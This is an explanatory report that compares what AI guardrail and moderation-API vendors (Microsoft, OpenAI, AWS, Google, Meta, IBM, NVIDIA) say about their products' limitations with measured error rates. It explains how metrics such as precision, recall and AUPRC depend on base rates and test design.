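# Do the stated limitations of AI safety products match their measured failures?

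## What are guardrails and moderation APIs, and how are their errors counted?

A guardrail is a classifier or a set of rules that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and can block or flag them. A moderation API is a hosted service that takes text or an image from a customer and returns scores or flags for categories of harmful content, such as hate or self-harm. Vendors, the organisations that make these products, publish documents on what the products may get wrong, and independent researchers measure their actual errors. Both accounts matter to deployers, the businesses and developers that build these tools into their own products. To compare the two, a deployer has to know how the product processes a message and how testers count its errors.

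### Three kinds of product

Some guardrails are models that anyone can download, and a downloaded model stays the same until the deployer replaces it. In June 2026 the chip company NVIDIA put one on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), it is a small language model of 4 billion parameters, made by training Google's Gemma 3 further on safety data. The deployer runs it on its own hardware and gives it a user's prompt, along with an image or the main model's reply if there is one. It labels the prompt and any reply "safe" or "unsafe" and, on request, lists the categories violated.

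In a cloud guardrail service, the vendor runs the classifiers and the deployer only configures them. One example is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards. Content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to talk a model out of its instructions). The deployer can also ban topics, ban exact words, and block or mask personal data. The last two safeguards check replies against source documents and against logical rules. A single error rate for the whole service would mean little, because a word list and a classifier fail in quite different ways.

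The third kind is the hosted moderation API. OpenAI offers a free one that checks text and images against thirteen categories. For each item, it returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for every category. The API doesn't block anything, and OpenAI tells developers in its guide to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

Guardrails and moderation APIs overlap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an interface that only returns scores and leaves the action to the deployer, much as a moderation API does. For interpreting test results, who can change the product matters more than which type it is. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that AWS automatically updates the models behind its safeguards, and advises customers to keep testing. OpenAI also plans continuous upgrades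 and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. Older test results may therefore describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.

### The path of one message

Suppose a customer asks a hardware shop's chatbot which cleaning products must never be mixed. The question is sensible, but a correct answer names combinations that give off poisonous gas. The shop uses Bedrock Guardrails to check both the customer's messages and the language model's replies.

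The question first goes through the input check, where AWS runs all the configured safeguards in parallel. For each category, the content filter gives a confidence rating of none, low, medium or high that the text is harmful. If it rates this question medium for misconduct, whether the customer gets an answer depends on a setting called filter strength, which AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes level by level. At low strength the filter blocks only content rated high. At medium strength it blocks medium and high, and at high strength it blocks low as well. So a shop on the low setting answers the question and a shop on the medium setting refuses it, even though the classifier and the rating are the same. Filter strength is a threshold, but a higher strength means that a lower rating is enough for a block.

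If the input check blocks the question, the customer sees a fixed message configured by the shop, and the service discards whatever the language model was producing. Otherwise, the model's reply goes through the output check. In this example, a classifier may well rate the reply as more harmful than the question because the reply lists gases. Similarly, OpenAI's guide notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the output check blocks the reply, the customer sees the fixed message instead. For personal data, the service can mask the sensitive part rather than replace the whole reply. A reply that passes reaches the customer unchanged.

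Not every product uses both checks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking company ran in partnership with NVIDIA, gives a reason for each. Blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main model, while an output check can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt. Output checks add delay, though, because the deployer may have to hold the text back until the check finishes.

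Numeric scores give a deployer finer control than four levels do, but their meaning varies by service. AWS's score-only interface uses six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. AWS's *Score definitions* defines the score for harmful content as severity, meaning how strongly the content matches the category, and explicitly not as the model's confidence. OpenAI defines its category scores as the model's confidence. A deployer therefore can't use a threshold that works well on one service, such as 0.6, to choose the threshold for the other.

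Many downloadable guardrails return only a word, with no score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local language contexts, uses the probability that the model gave to its first output token, "safe" or "unsafe", as the score. Mistral AI built the same idea into a guardrail that it released in August 2026 and described in *Introducing Shieldstral*. The deployer writes its policy as a yes-or-no question, and the relative weight of "yes" and "no" becomes the score. With a score, a deployer can block content above one threshold and send borderline content to a human reviewer or a larger model. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, present a guide to this kind of routing from ROOST, a non-profit that supplies open safety tools.

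### Counting the errors

To test a guardrail, researchers run it on items labeled harmful or harmless and compare its results with the labels. By convention, "positive" means harmful, so a true positive is a harmful item that the guardrail flagged. The usual measures are all ratios of the counts of the four possible outcomes.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches (the true positives). The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail wrongly flags. Ponak and colleagues describe a false positive from 1996, when people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because a profanity filter matched a four-letter profanity within the town's name.

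Precision is the share of the items the guardrail flagged that were really harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Accuracy is the share of all items that the guardrail classified correctly.

A guardrail's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how much of the traffic is harmful. If a filter with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate receives 10,000 prompts, of which 7% (700) are harmful, it catches 560 of the harmful prompts and misses 140. It also wrongly flags 465 of the 9,300 harmless prompts, so only about 55% of its 1,025 flags are correct. On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter's precision would be about 94%.

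| | 7% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 560 | 4,000 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 140 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 465 | 250 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 55% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 88% |

A vendor who tested on the balanced set could truthfully report 94% precision, while a deployer with the first kind of traffic would find that nearly half the flags fall on innocent users. Both figures are correct, and the filter is the same in both columns. If only 1% of the traffic is harmful, precision drops to about 14%. Accuracy is misleading too, because it is higher in the column where the flags are less reliable. A filter that flagged nothing would still be 93% accurate on that traffic.

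The 7% figure is realistic for at least one chatbot. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a test set from real user queries to an open-source chatbot, and roughly 7% of the test prompts are toxic. Measured results show a similar gap. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports on a guardrail that caught 86% of harmful prompts on the WildGuardMix test set and 88% on ToxicChat, but its precision was 92% on the first and 56% on the second. The base rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the two sets also differ in their prompts and in what their labellers counted as harmful. But when 7% of prompts are harmful, 88% recall and 56% precision imply a false-positive rate of only about 5%, which would look respectable on its own.

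F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision. Artificial Analysis ranks guardrails by their average F1 over three test sets, including ToxicChat and XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. The filter in the table would score about 0.65 on a set with ToxicChat's share of unsafe prompts and 0.86 on one with XSTest's, so the average depends partly on which sets are chosen. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed, which is the sensible remedy.

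A guardrail can also have a fairly high F1 while missing many harmful items. NVIDIA reports an F1 of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.55 for Nemotron 3.5 on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of prompts with images. Those two numbers are consistent if every item in the set is harmful. In that case, false positives are impossible, so precision is 100% and accuracy equals recall. The model would then have missed 45% of the items.

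Recall alone is no better as a headline figure. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model reads). One, from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. In the 7% example, it would have stopped about 7,660 of the 9,300 harmless prompts. Smaller differences can also matter. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), versions of Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

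All these figures are measured at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent content. AUC ("area under the curve") is meant to judge the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUC compares one harmful item with one harmless item, it does not depend on the share of traffic that is harmful, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. For this reason *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), where only 3.7% of the data are harmful, gives more weight to F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for finance, healthcare and law, also reports how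 much harm the guardrail catches when the threshold is set to wrongly block 1% or 5% of safe items, which is closer to the decision a deployer has to make.

A false-positive rate depends on which harmless items the tester chose. NVIDIA estimated rates between 0.1% and 6% for Nemotron 3.5 on three general benchmarks of questions about images, which it assumed were entirely safe. XSTest is a harder test because its 250 safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests. The hardware shop's question about cleaning products is more like the prompts in XSTest.

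A single recall figure can also hide differences between the groups it averages over. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, discuss an OpenAI classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It correctly flagged about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported.

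### Where vendors write limitations down

A limitation claim is any statement by a vendor about what its product cannot do, what it does badly or what the vendor never tested it on. These claims are spread across several kinds of document, which have different writers and readers.

A model's developers write its model card for people deciding whether and how to use the model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, a card covers the training process and data, performance figures, and strengths and weaknesses for specific uses, and it helps deployers decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. The card that OpenAI (2026) published for its child-abuse image classifier has sections on known limitations and on how to understand precision. For the predecessor of Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA listed technical limitations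 in a separate "subcard" rather than on the main page. Research teams sometimes add a technical report for specialist readers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, for example, has its own limitations section.

Cloud companies write comparable documents about whole services, for the customers who build on them. Microsoft's are called transparency notes, and AWS's are called service cards. AWS (2024) describes a service card as a single place to find intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on getting good performance.

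The user guide is for developers who are already writing code. The vendor's documentation staff maintain it, and limitations appear in notes beside the settings or file formats they affect. OpenAI's warning about recalibration is one of these notes.

Terms of service and licences are contracts written by the vendor's lawyers, and they bind the deployer even if its engineers haven't read them. On its download page for a packaged version of Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA (2026) makes users responsible for ensuring that their use of its models complies with the law.

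## What do vendors say their products cannot do?

Most vendors admit somewhere that their product makes mistakes, but some of these admissions are far more useful to deployers than others. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, a hosted moderation API, contains both kinds. In a copy archived in November 2024, which Microsoft may have revised since, the company warns that the product "might not be perfectly accurate in detecting inappropriate content". That warning would fit a product that missed one harmful post in a million or one that missed half of them. Microsoft also lists the eight languages in which the product is available. A forum with mostly Polish users can tell from that list that it should look elsewhere, or at least run its own tests first.

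Limitation claims can be sorted by how testable they are. A hedge is a claim so general that no test result could contradict it. A scope limit lists languages, harm categories, formats or lengths that the product does not cover, so testers know which items to treat separately. A directional warning states a condition and the kind of error to expect under it, such as more missed harm in edited images. Testers can check it by measuring errors with and without the condition. Claims with a number are the easiest to check if the vendor explains what it measured and on which data.

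### Hedges

NVIDIA's hedge is the least specific. The subcard for its *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, the predecessor of Nemotron 3.5, lists as a potential risk that the model may flag content "as a false positive/false negative under a certain unsafe category". This is true of every classifier, good or bad. Microsoft explains its own hedge by saying that machine learning "can have biases and errors", which is just as general. Microsoft also warns that its service might struggle with large volumes of content, but doesn't say how large.

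OpenAI's warning about bias is a borderline case. In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a document about the model behind its moderation API, OpenAI writes that its models "may also suffer from counterfactual bias towards certain demographic attributes". This means the same sentence may get a different score when it is about a different group. To reduce the problem, OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them either with real groups, to make hateful examples, or with objects such as a black blanket, to make harmless ones. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But OpenAI names no group for which the current model does worse, and gives no measure of the bias that remains.

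Some specific-sounding warnings are true by definition. Microsoft advises customers not to set the severity level for blocking too low, because the system might flag harmless content, or too high, because harmful content might get through. This is sound advice for a beginner, but it applies to any classifier with a threshold, so a deployer learns nothing from it about Azure in particular.

### Scope limits

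Language is the most common scope limit. IBM writes in its documentation for version 3.3 of Granite Guardian, its downloadable guardrail, that the model is "only trained and tested on English data". The limit also applies to version 4.1, released in April 2026, according to *Granite Guardian 4.1*, the model's page in Ollama's catalogue of downloadable models.

Other vendors list the languages they support, but parts of their lists are vague. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* compares the two tiers of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. It lists English, French and Spanish for the Classic tier but promises only "extensive language support" for the Standard tier. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists 14 languages for Google's text moderation service. Nine have full support, and the other five, including Hindi and Arabic, have "limited" support. The page does not define "limited", so a miss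 rate of either 20% or 80% in Arabic would be consistent with it.

NVIDIA's model cards for Nemotron 3.5 list different supported languages. The card on Hugging Face lists twelve, while the one in NVIDIA's own model catalogue lists nine, leaving out Dutch, Italian and Korean.

Limits on format are easier to overlook. Seven of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation API work only on text. If a developer sends an image with no text, the API returns a score of 0 for all seven, so a racist cartoon sent on its own gets the lowest possible score for hate. The developer can tell that the image was not checked for hate only by looking at a separate field that lists which inputs each score applies to. When a model can call external tools, the API checks what the model sends to a tool and what comes back, if these appear in the conversation, but not the tool's name or description. AWS does not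 support guardrails on models that generate images, on embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching) or on reranking models (which sort search results).

A scope limit helps only if the deployer can recognise the items that fall outside it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that Llama Guard 4, the company's downloadable guardrail for text and images, is "not designed to perform image-only classification". A developer can design around that. It also states that the model does not support images made with generative AI. This limit is just as clear but much harder to act on, because a website whose users upload pictures often cannot tell which ones are AI-generated.

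Microsoft's note has a different problem. It lists intended uses that the product's categories don't cover. The product detects hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but Microsoft suggests that shops use it to screen reviews for fakes and that news sites use it to help prevent the spread of misinformation. A customer could perhaps define a custom category for fake reviews, but would have to supply the definition and the examples. Someone who read only the intended uses could easily buy the product for something its standard filters can't do.

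### Warnings that name a direction

AWS gives one of the most useful warnings of this kind because it explains which error to expect (a false flag), where to expect it and why. Bedrock Guardrails can run a grounding check, which compares a chatbot's reply with a source document to catch invented facts. AWS warns that in the Classic tier, strict grounding may block "too many valid responses" when replies summarise the source or reason from it instead of restating it. Suppose the hardware shop's paint manual gives a drying time of four hours, and a customer who painted a door at noon asks about the second coat. "You can start this evening" is correct, but a strict check might well block it because no sentence in the manual says so.

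The warning appears in a list of reasons to choose the Standard tier, which is typical of how AWS presents Classic's weaknesses. For example, AWS says protection against prompt attacks "performs more consistently and reliably" on Standard. Classic customers can infer that their protection is less reliable, but not by how much, because AWS gives no error rate for either tier and describes Classic's performance only as "established".

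Google warns that its scores measure how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how severe the content is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up", even though many people would find the second sentence worse. A deployer who blocks only high-scoring text may therefore let through some of the most severe content.

In several of its warnings, Microsoft also gives the direction of the expected error. It expects Azure to miss harmful content in edited or unclear images, and to lag behind new slang. It also says that a text call can hold at most 1,000 characters and that "the fewer characters, the more accurate the result will be". Anyone could test that claim, and it may not hold everywhere, since a shorter text has less context. Microsoft warns in the same note that the service might be unable to take context into account.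 If a deployer cuts a 5,000-character post into five pieces, a threat spread over two of them could look harmless in each.

OpenAI's clearest admission concerns gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that label content according to a deployer's written policy. In its *Technical Report* (October 2025) on the models, OpenAI states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. OpenAI doesn't specify whether such a classifier would miss fewer violations or wrongly flag less content, but the claim is useful because it identifies the alternative and what it requires. A large platform with years of moderators' decisions probably has enough examples to train its own classifier, while a start-up with a new policy and no data does not.

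The second limitation in the same report is that the models are slow and need a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, called Safety Reasoner, and first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content that model should examine. IBM makes a comparable concession by recommending its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, and a much smaller model for deployers who need a guardrail that responds quickly.

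### Claims with a number

OpenAI's document on its moderation model, dated 2 June 2026, reports a score for every category, from a low of 0.637 for threatening harassment to a high of 0.950 for sexual content. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. AUPRC depends on the share of the test set that is harmful, and random guessing would score about the same as that share. A score of 0.637 would therefore be impressive if 3% of the test texts were threats, but poor if half were. The document doesn't give the share. It also gives no threshold, so a deployer can't work out how many threats the API would miss in practice.

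OpenAI also discloses that the scores cover only text, although six categories accept images too, and that the tests date from September 2024, when it released the model. The tests were therefore twenty months old when the document came out.

OpenAI reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an unusually strict test. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would require about 85.7% accuracy on each of five policies (0.857⁵ ≈ 0.463), or about 92.6% on each of ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the error rate for a single policy. They can still compare models, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on the same test.

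The report also includes a table of general-knowledge exam scores in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scores between 60% in Yoruba and 85% in Spanish. OpenAI warns that these scores do not directly measure how well the model classifies content.

A vendor's figures can also show that an upgrade made something slightly worse. Granite Guardian's F1 on safety tests with unfamiliar data fell from 0.81 in version 3.3 to 0.79 in version 4.1, according to Ollama. On a test of judging whether a text meets several constraints at once, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rose from 0.458 to 0.844. The drop in F1 may be noise, but a deployer who only wants to catch harmful prompts still has no obvious reason to upgrade.

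NVIDIA publishes the most figures, but again its two cards for Nemotron 3.5 differ. On XSTest, which contains many harmless prompts with alarming words, the F1 for prompts is 0.85 on the Hugging Face card and 0.77 in the catalogue. The catalogue also reports an F1 of only 0.38 on RTVLM, a test with images. The Hugging Face card leaves this benchmark out, so a deployer who saw only that card would not know about the weak result. The two cards may describe different versions of the model, because the sample code in the catalogue loads a model with another name.

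### Eight products side by side

In the table, "none" means that the documents named in that row contain no such claim. The vendor may have published one elsewhere.

| Product | Source and version | Hedge | Scope limit | Directional warning | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft, archived November 2024 | "might not be perfectly accurate" | Eight languages; 1,000 characters per call | Misses in edited images and new slang | None |
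| OpenAI moderation API | OpenAI, June 2026, and OpenAI's guide, undated | Possible bias against unnamed groups | Seven categories are text only | False flags on refusals | AUPRC of 0.637 to 0.950 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | None | Text only | Trained classifiers can do better | 46.3% accuracy across several policies |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | AWS, undated | None | Classic tier: three languages | Strict grounding blocks valid replies | None |
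| Google text moderation | Google Cloud, undated | Scores are "only predictions" | Nine languages in full, five "limited" | Severe content can score low | None |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, undated | None | No image-only checks; no AI-generated images | None | None; refers to a separate model card |
| Granite Guardian | IBM, version 3.3, and Ollama, version 4.1, April 2026 | Adversarial attacks may cause harmful outputs | English only | None | F1 of 0.79 on safety tests |
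| Nemotron 3.5 | NVIDIA, June 2026 | None | Twelve languages; one image | None | F1 by benchmark; false-positive rates of 0.1% to 6% |

Vendors state a scope limit for every product, probably because these limits are easy to write. A vendor knows which languages it trained on without running any tests. A directional warning requires someone to have seen the product fail, and three of the eight rows have no such warning.

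These documents report measured performance for only one of the four hosted services, OpenAI's. Customers of the other three can't download the models and test them on their own machines, but they can send test items through the services.

Amazon has a suitable format for stating these limits, the service card, but it may not have published one for Bedrock Guardrails. A search found none, and AWS doesn't mention one on its sales page or in its comparison of the tiers. If there isn't one, customers have to collect the limits from notes scattered through the user guide.

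### The same products on their sales pages

AWS advertises on its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, that the service's content filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images.

Taken literally, "up to 88%" is a ceiling, so it is consistent with a test in which the filters blocked 40% of harmful images, or none. Only a result better than 88% would contradict it. The phrase can also serve as a limitation claim, since it implies that at least 12% of harmful content gets through in the best case.

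The phrase "up to 88%" doesn't give a deployer enough information to predict its own results. The 88% might be the best result among several categories, kinds of image or filter strengths, and AWS does not specify which. Unless all the results were equal, the average was lower. AWS also omits the rate of false flags, which tends to rise with filter strength, along with the share of harm blocked. Reporting only the share of attacks caught would hide the main weakness of Deepset's prompt injection detector, which caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

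It is unclear what the 88% measures. In a blog post on the general release of the image filters, AWS wrote that they detect harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy". But the share of harmful content blocked is recall, not accuracy. On a test set with both harmful and harmless items, the two can both be 88% only if the false-positive rate is 12%. For the chatbot with 10,000 prompts, 9,300 of them harmless, that would mean 1,116 wrongly blocked prompts. If every item in the test set was harmful, the figure doesn't measure false positives. One of the two texts may also be loosely worded.

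The second figure on the product page is for Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's replies against logical rules. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in identifying correct replies, but also promises "provably truthful responses". These claims are hard to reconcile. A proof can establish that a reply agrees with the rules, but AWS generates the rules from a document that the customer uploads, then has the customer test and refine them. If a rule is wrong, a false reply could presumably pass the check with a valid proof.

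Microsoft's sales language differs from its note mainly in the verbs. On *Foundry Safety*, a sales page covering the same four kinds of harm, Microsoft invites customers to "detect and block" them with "robust guardrails". In the note, Microsoft recommends using the product to help people make judgements "rather than fully automating a process". It also wants a human moderator to review flagged content, so a customer who followed the note would have to budget for moderators.

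IBM's documentation limits Granite Guardian to English, but IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* promotes earlier versions of the model for their results on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets compiled by researchers at the European Commission. Some of the tests are in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and IBM highlights the model's capabilities in "languages the models had not been explicitly trained on". Both statements can be true, since the model may cope with Spanish although IBM never trained it to, and IBM may not want to promise that it will. A cautious deployer with Spanish customers would conclude that IBM has some encouraging evidence but offers no support for using the model in Spanish.

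OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) indirectly discloses a weakness of the old model by reporting that the new one was 6.4 times better in Telugu, a language of southern India. OpenAI's chart for this comparison uses a weighted version of the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't exceed 1. If the 6.4 refers to that measure, the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu. Deployers using the old model in Telugu would have benefited from having that number earlier. OpenAI also reports that the new model improved in 98% of the 40 languages tested, or all but one, but does not name the exception. In its June 2026 document, OpenAI omits the exception and writes that the model "improved accuracy across forty languages".

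### Why vendors write in general terms

Microsoft says "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for Azure AI Content Safety because customers use it in many different ways. Performance depends on customers' data and the severity level they choose for blocking content.

This argument correctly rules out a single estimate for all customers, which would mislead most of them. A filter's precision can fall from 94% to 55% just because less of the traffic is harmful, and moving the threshold changes every error rate except in trivial cases. But a vendor could still publish recall and false-positive rates on a named test set, at each setting, with a warning that other data will give other results. Azure has four severity levels, so its table would be short. OpenAI publishes a score for each category, even though its customers are at least as varied as Microsoft's.

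Microsoft instead advises customers to measure their own false-positive and false-negative rates before a large launch, and suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category. That sample can reveal a very high error rate but is too small to estimate the rate precisely. If the product misses 5 of 50 harmful items, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Microsoft does describe the evaluation as a process of repeated rounds, but a small company may never get to the later ones, and Microsoft is in a much better position to run one large test for everybody.

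Vendors may also be vague to avoid helping attackers, though none of the seven gives this reason in the documents above, and it would fit their behaviour poorly. Someone who learns that a filter misses words with swapped letters can start swapping letters. But Microsoft and IBM publish lists of supported languages, which are a fairly good guide to evading a filter because an attacker can write in a language that is not listed. An average miss rate on a public test set would help an attacker much less.

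## When does a test result contradict a vendor's document?

A test result contradicts a vendor's document only if the document makes a claim that the result rules out. Few stated limitations are specific enough to be ruled out. If a guardrail misses 40% of threats and its vendor never mentioned threats, the document is incomplete but not false. An omission may leave a deployer just as badly off as a false claim, so it helps to distinguish more outcomes than "true" and "false".

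### What a comparison can find

Suppose a tester finds that a moderation API misses 40% of threats written in new slang. A vendor who warned about new slang, as Microsoft did, disclosed the failure specifically, and its customers could have planned for it, although they wouldn't have known its size. A vendor who wrote only that the product "might not be perfectly accurate" disclosed the failure only with a general hedge. A vendor who wrote nothing relevant didn't disclose it.

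A vendor's warning that its product "might" fail shouldn't count as a match, because no test result can contradict it, not even a perfect score. If evaluators accepted it as a correct prediction, any vendor could get a flawless record by publishing one such sentence. That vendor would also look better than a competitor that published a miss rate for slang and got it wrong by five points, even though the competitor's customers would know far more about what they were using.

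Sometimes a vendor discloses a weakness and testers don't find it. AWS warns that strict grounding checks in the Classic tier of Bedrock Guardrails may block valid replies. If a tester sends 50 valid replies and the service blocks none, AWS may have fixed the problem, or its warning may have been too cautious. The sample may also be too small, since a service that wrongly blocks nearly 6% of valid replies would still block none of the 50 about one time in twenty. Outdated warnings can also do harm by putting deployers off a feature that would have worked for them.

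### What makes a comparison unfair

The easiest mistake to spot is treating a failure outside a product's stated scope as a contradiction of the vendor's document. IBM discloses that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, so a poor result in French doesn't contradict IBM's document. The result is still useful to someone deploying the product in French, but it doesn't reveal a limitation that IBM left out.

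Settings are harder to judge because the deployer chooses them. A tester who runs Bedrock Guardrails at low filter strength will find more misses than one who runs it at high strength. The problem is greatest for gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI leaves the policy entirely to the developer (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), so test results depend on the policy the testers write or borrow. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of guardrails that follow written policies, found that gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when testers had organised the relevant part of the policy for it than when it had to work through the whole policy.

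*OwlSight* (2026), a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, shows a fairer way to set up such a test. For three of the four guardrails it compared, it put the criteria into the closest policy format each one supports, which for Llama Guard 4 meant adding a custom category. Before the evaluation began, it also fixed the rules for turning each guardrail's output into a label, so nobody could adjust them to improve a result.

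A test and a document may also describe different versions of a product. The Perspective API, a hosted service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues resubmitted, unchanged, about 99,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored by 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number it rated as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

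Labels written by people can be wrong. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers who judged the same question and answer agreed on whether it was safe about 82% of the time, so when a guardrail disagrees with one of those workers' labels, the label may be wrong. *GuardReasoner* (2025) introduced a guardrail that reasons before it answers. On one test set, the guardrail's largest version scored 72.0 with the original labels and 83.4 with corrected ones.

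A guardrail can also do well because its training data included the test items. *GuardNet* (2026) tested a prompt injection detector from Protect AI on two benchmarks. The detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on the benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on the other, which was new to it. *GuardNet* treats the difference as evidence of memorisation. That is plausible, but the second benchmark may contain a kind of attack that the detector wasn't built to find.

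Finally, the evaluator may sell or promote a competing product. *AprielGuard* (2025) introduced a new guardrail and compared it with gpt-oss-safeguard, using the new guardrail's own categories and policy because OpenAI supplies no default. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) also compared its own guardrail with gpt-oss-safeguard, using its own 14-category policy. It was fair to OpenAI in following each competitor's instructions for formatting the policy and running gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning effort. But its own guardrail needed no written policy during the test, presumably because it had learned the 14 categories in training. The comparison is therefore useful mainly to customers who want exactly that policy.

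### Fourteen guardrails and 79,331 texts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of downloadable guardrails. The test was independent, since all three researchers work at Domyn, which made none of the 14 guardrails. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the texts labelled unsafe, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 25%. Harsh and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "dangerous".

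These numbers vary a great deal between the benchmark's four datasets, although they look like a serious failure that Meta and OpenAI should have disclosed. The table shows recall for four of the guardrails, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a small toxicity detector called EthicalEye.

| Dataset | Unsafe texts | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
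| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 22% | 20% | 80% | 71% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 63% | 36% | 95% | 31% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 93% | 83% | 55% | 23% |
| HarmBench | 103 | 92% | 81% | 100% | 7% |
| All | 43,393 | 33% | 25% | 84% | 60% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT are lists of harmful requests, the kind of input that most deployers of a chatbot guardrail worry about. Llama Guard 4 caught over 90% of the requests in each, but the two lists make up only 0.6% of the unsafe texts. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web, makes up 73%. With RealToxicityPrompts removed, Llama Guard 4's recall would be about 64% and gpt-oss-safeguard's about 37%.

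Harsh and colleagues labelled the RealToxicityPrompts texts using scores from Perspective rather than human judgments, so a guardrail "missed" a text if it disagreed with another classifier. If the scores are the ones published with the dataset in 2020, many of the labels are probably out of date, given what Pozzobon and colleagues found. Perspective also uses a different standard from Llama Guard. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, which describes a lot of text that no chatbot company would block. EthicalEye's results suggest that recall on RealToxicityPrompts mostly measures how well a guardrail detects this kind of rudeness. It has the third-highest recall of the 14 guardrails on that dataset, but the second-lowest on BeaverTails.

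The way Harsh and colleagues combined the scores is another problem. The dataset splits each sentence into an opening and a continuation. For each of seven kinds of toxicity, they averaged the scores of the two parts, and they labelled the text unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. But they write that they tested only prompts. If that means the guardrails received only the openings, some labels depend on words they didn't receive. For example, an opening with a score of 0.2 and a continuation with 0.9 for the same kind of toxicity would average 0.55, so a guardrail that passed the harmless opening would be counted as missing unsafe text.

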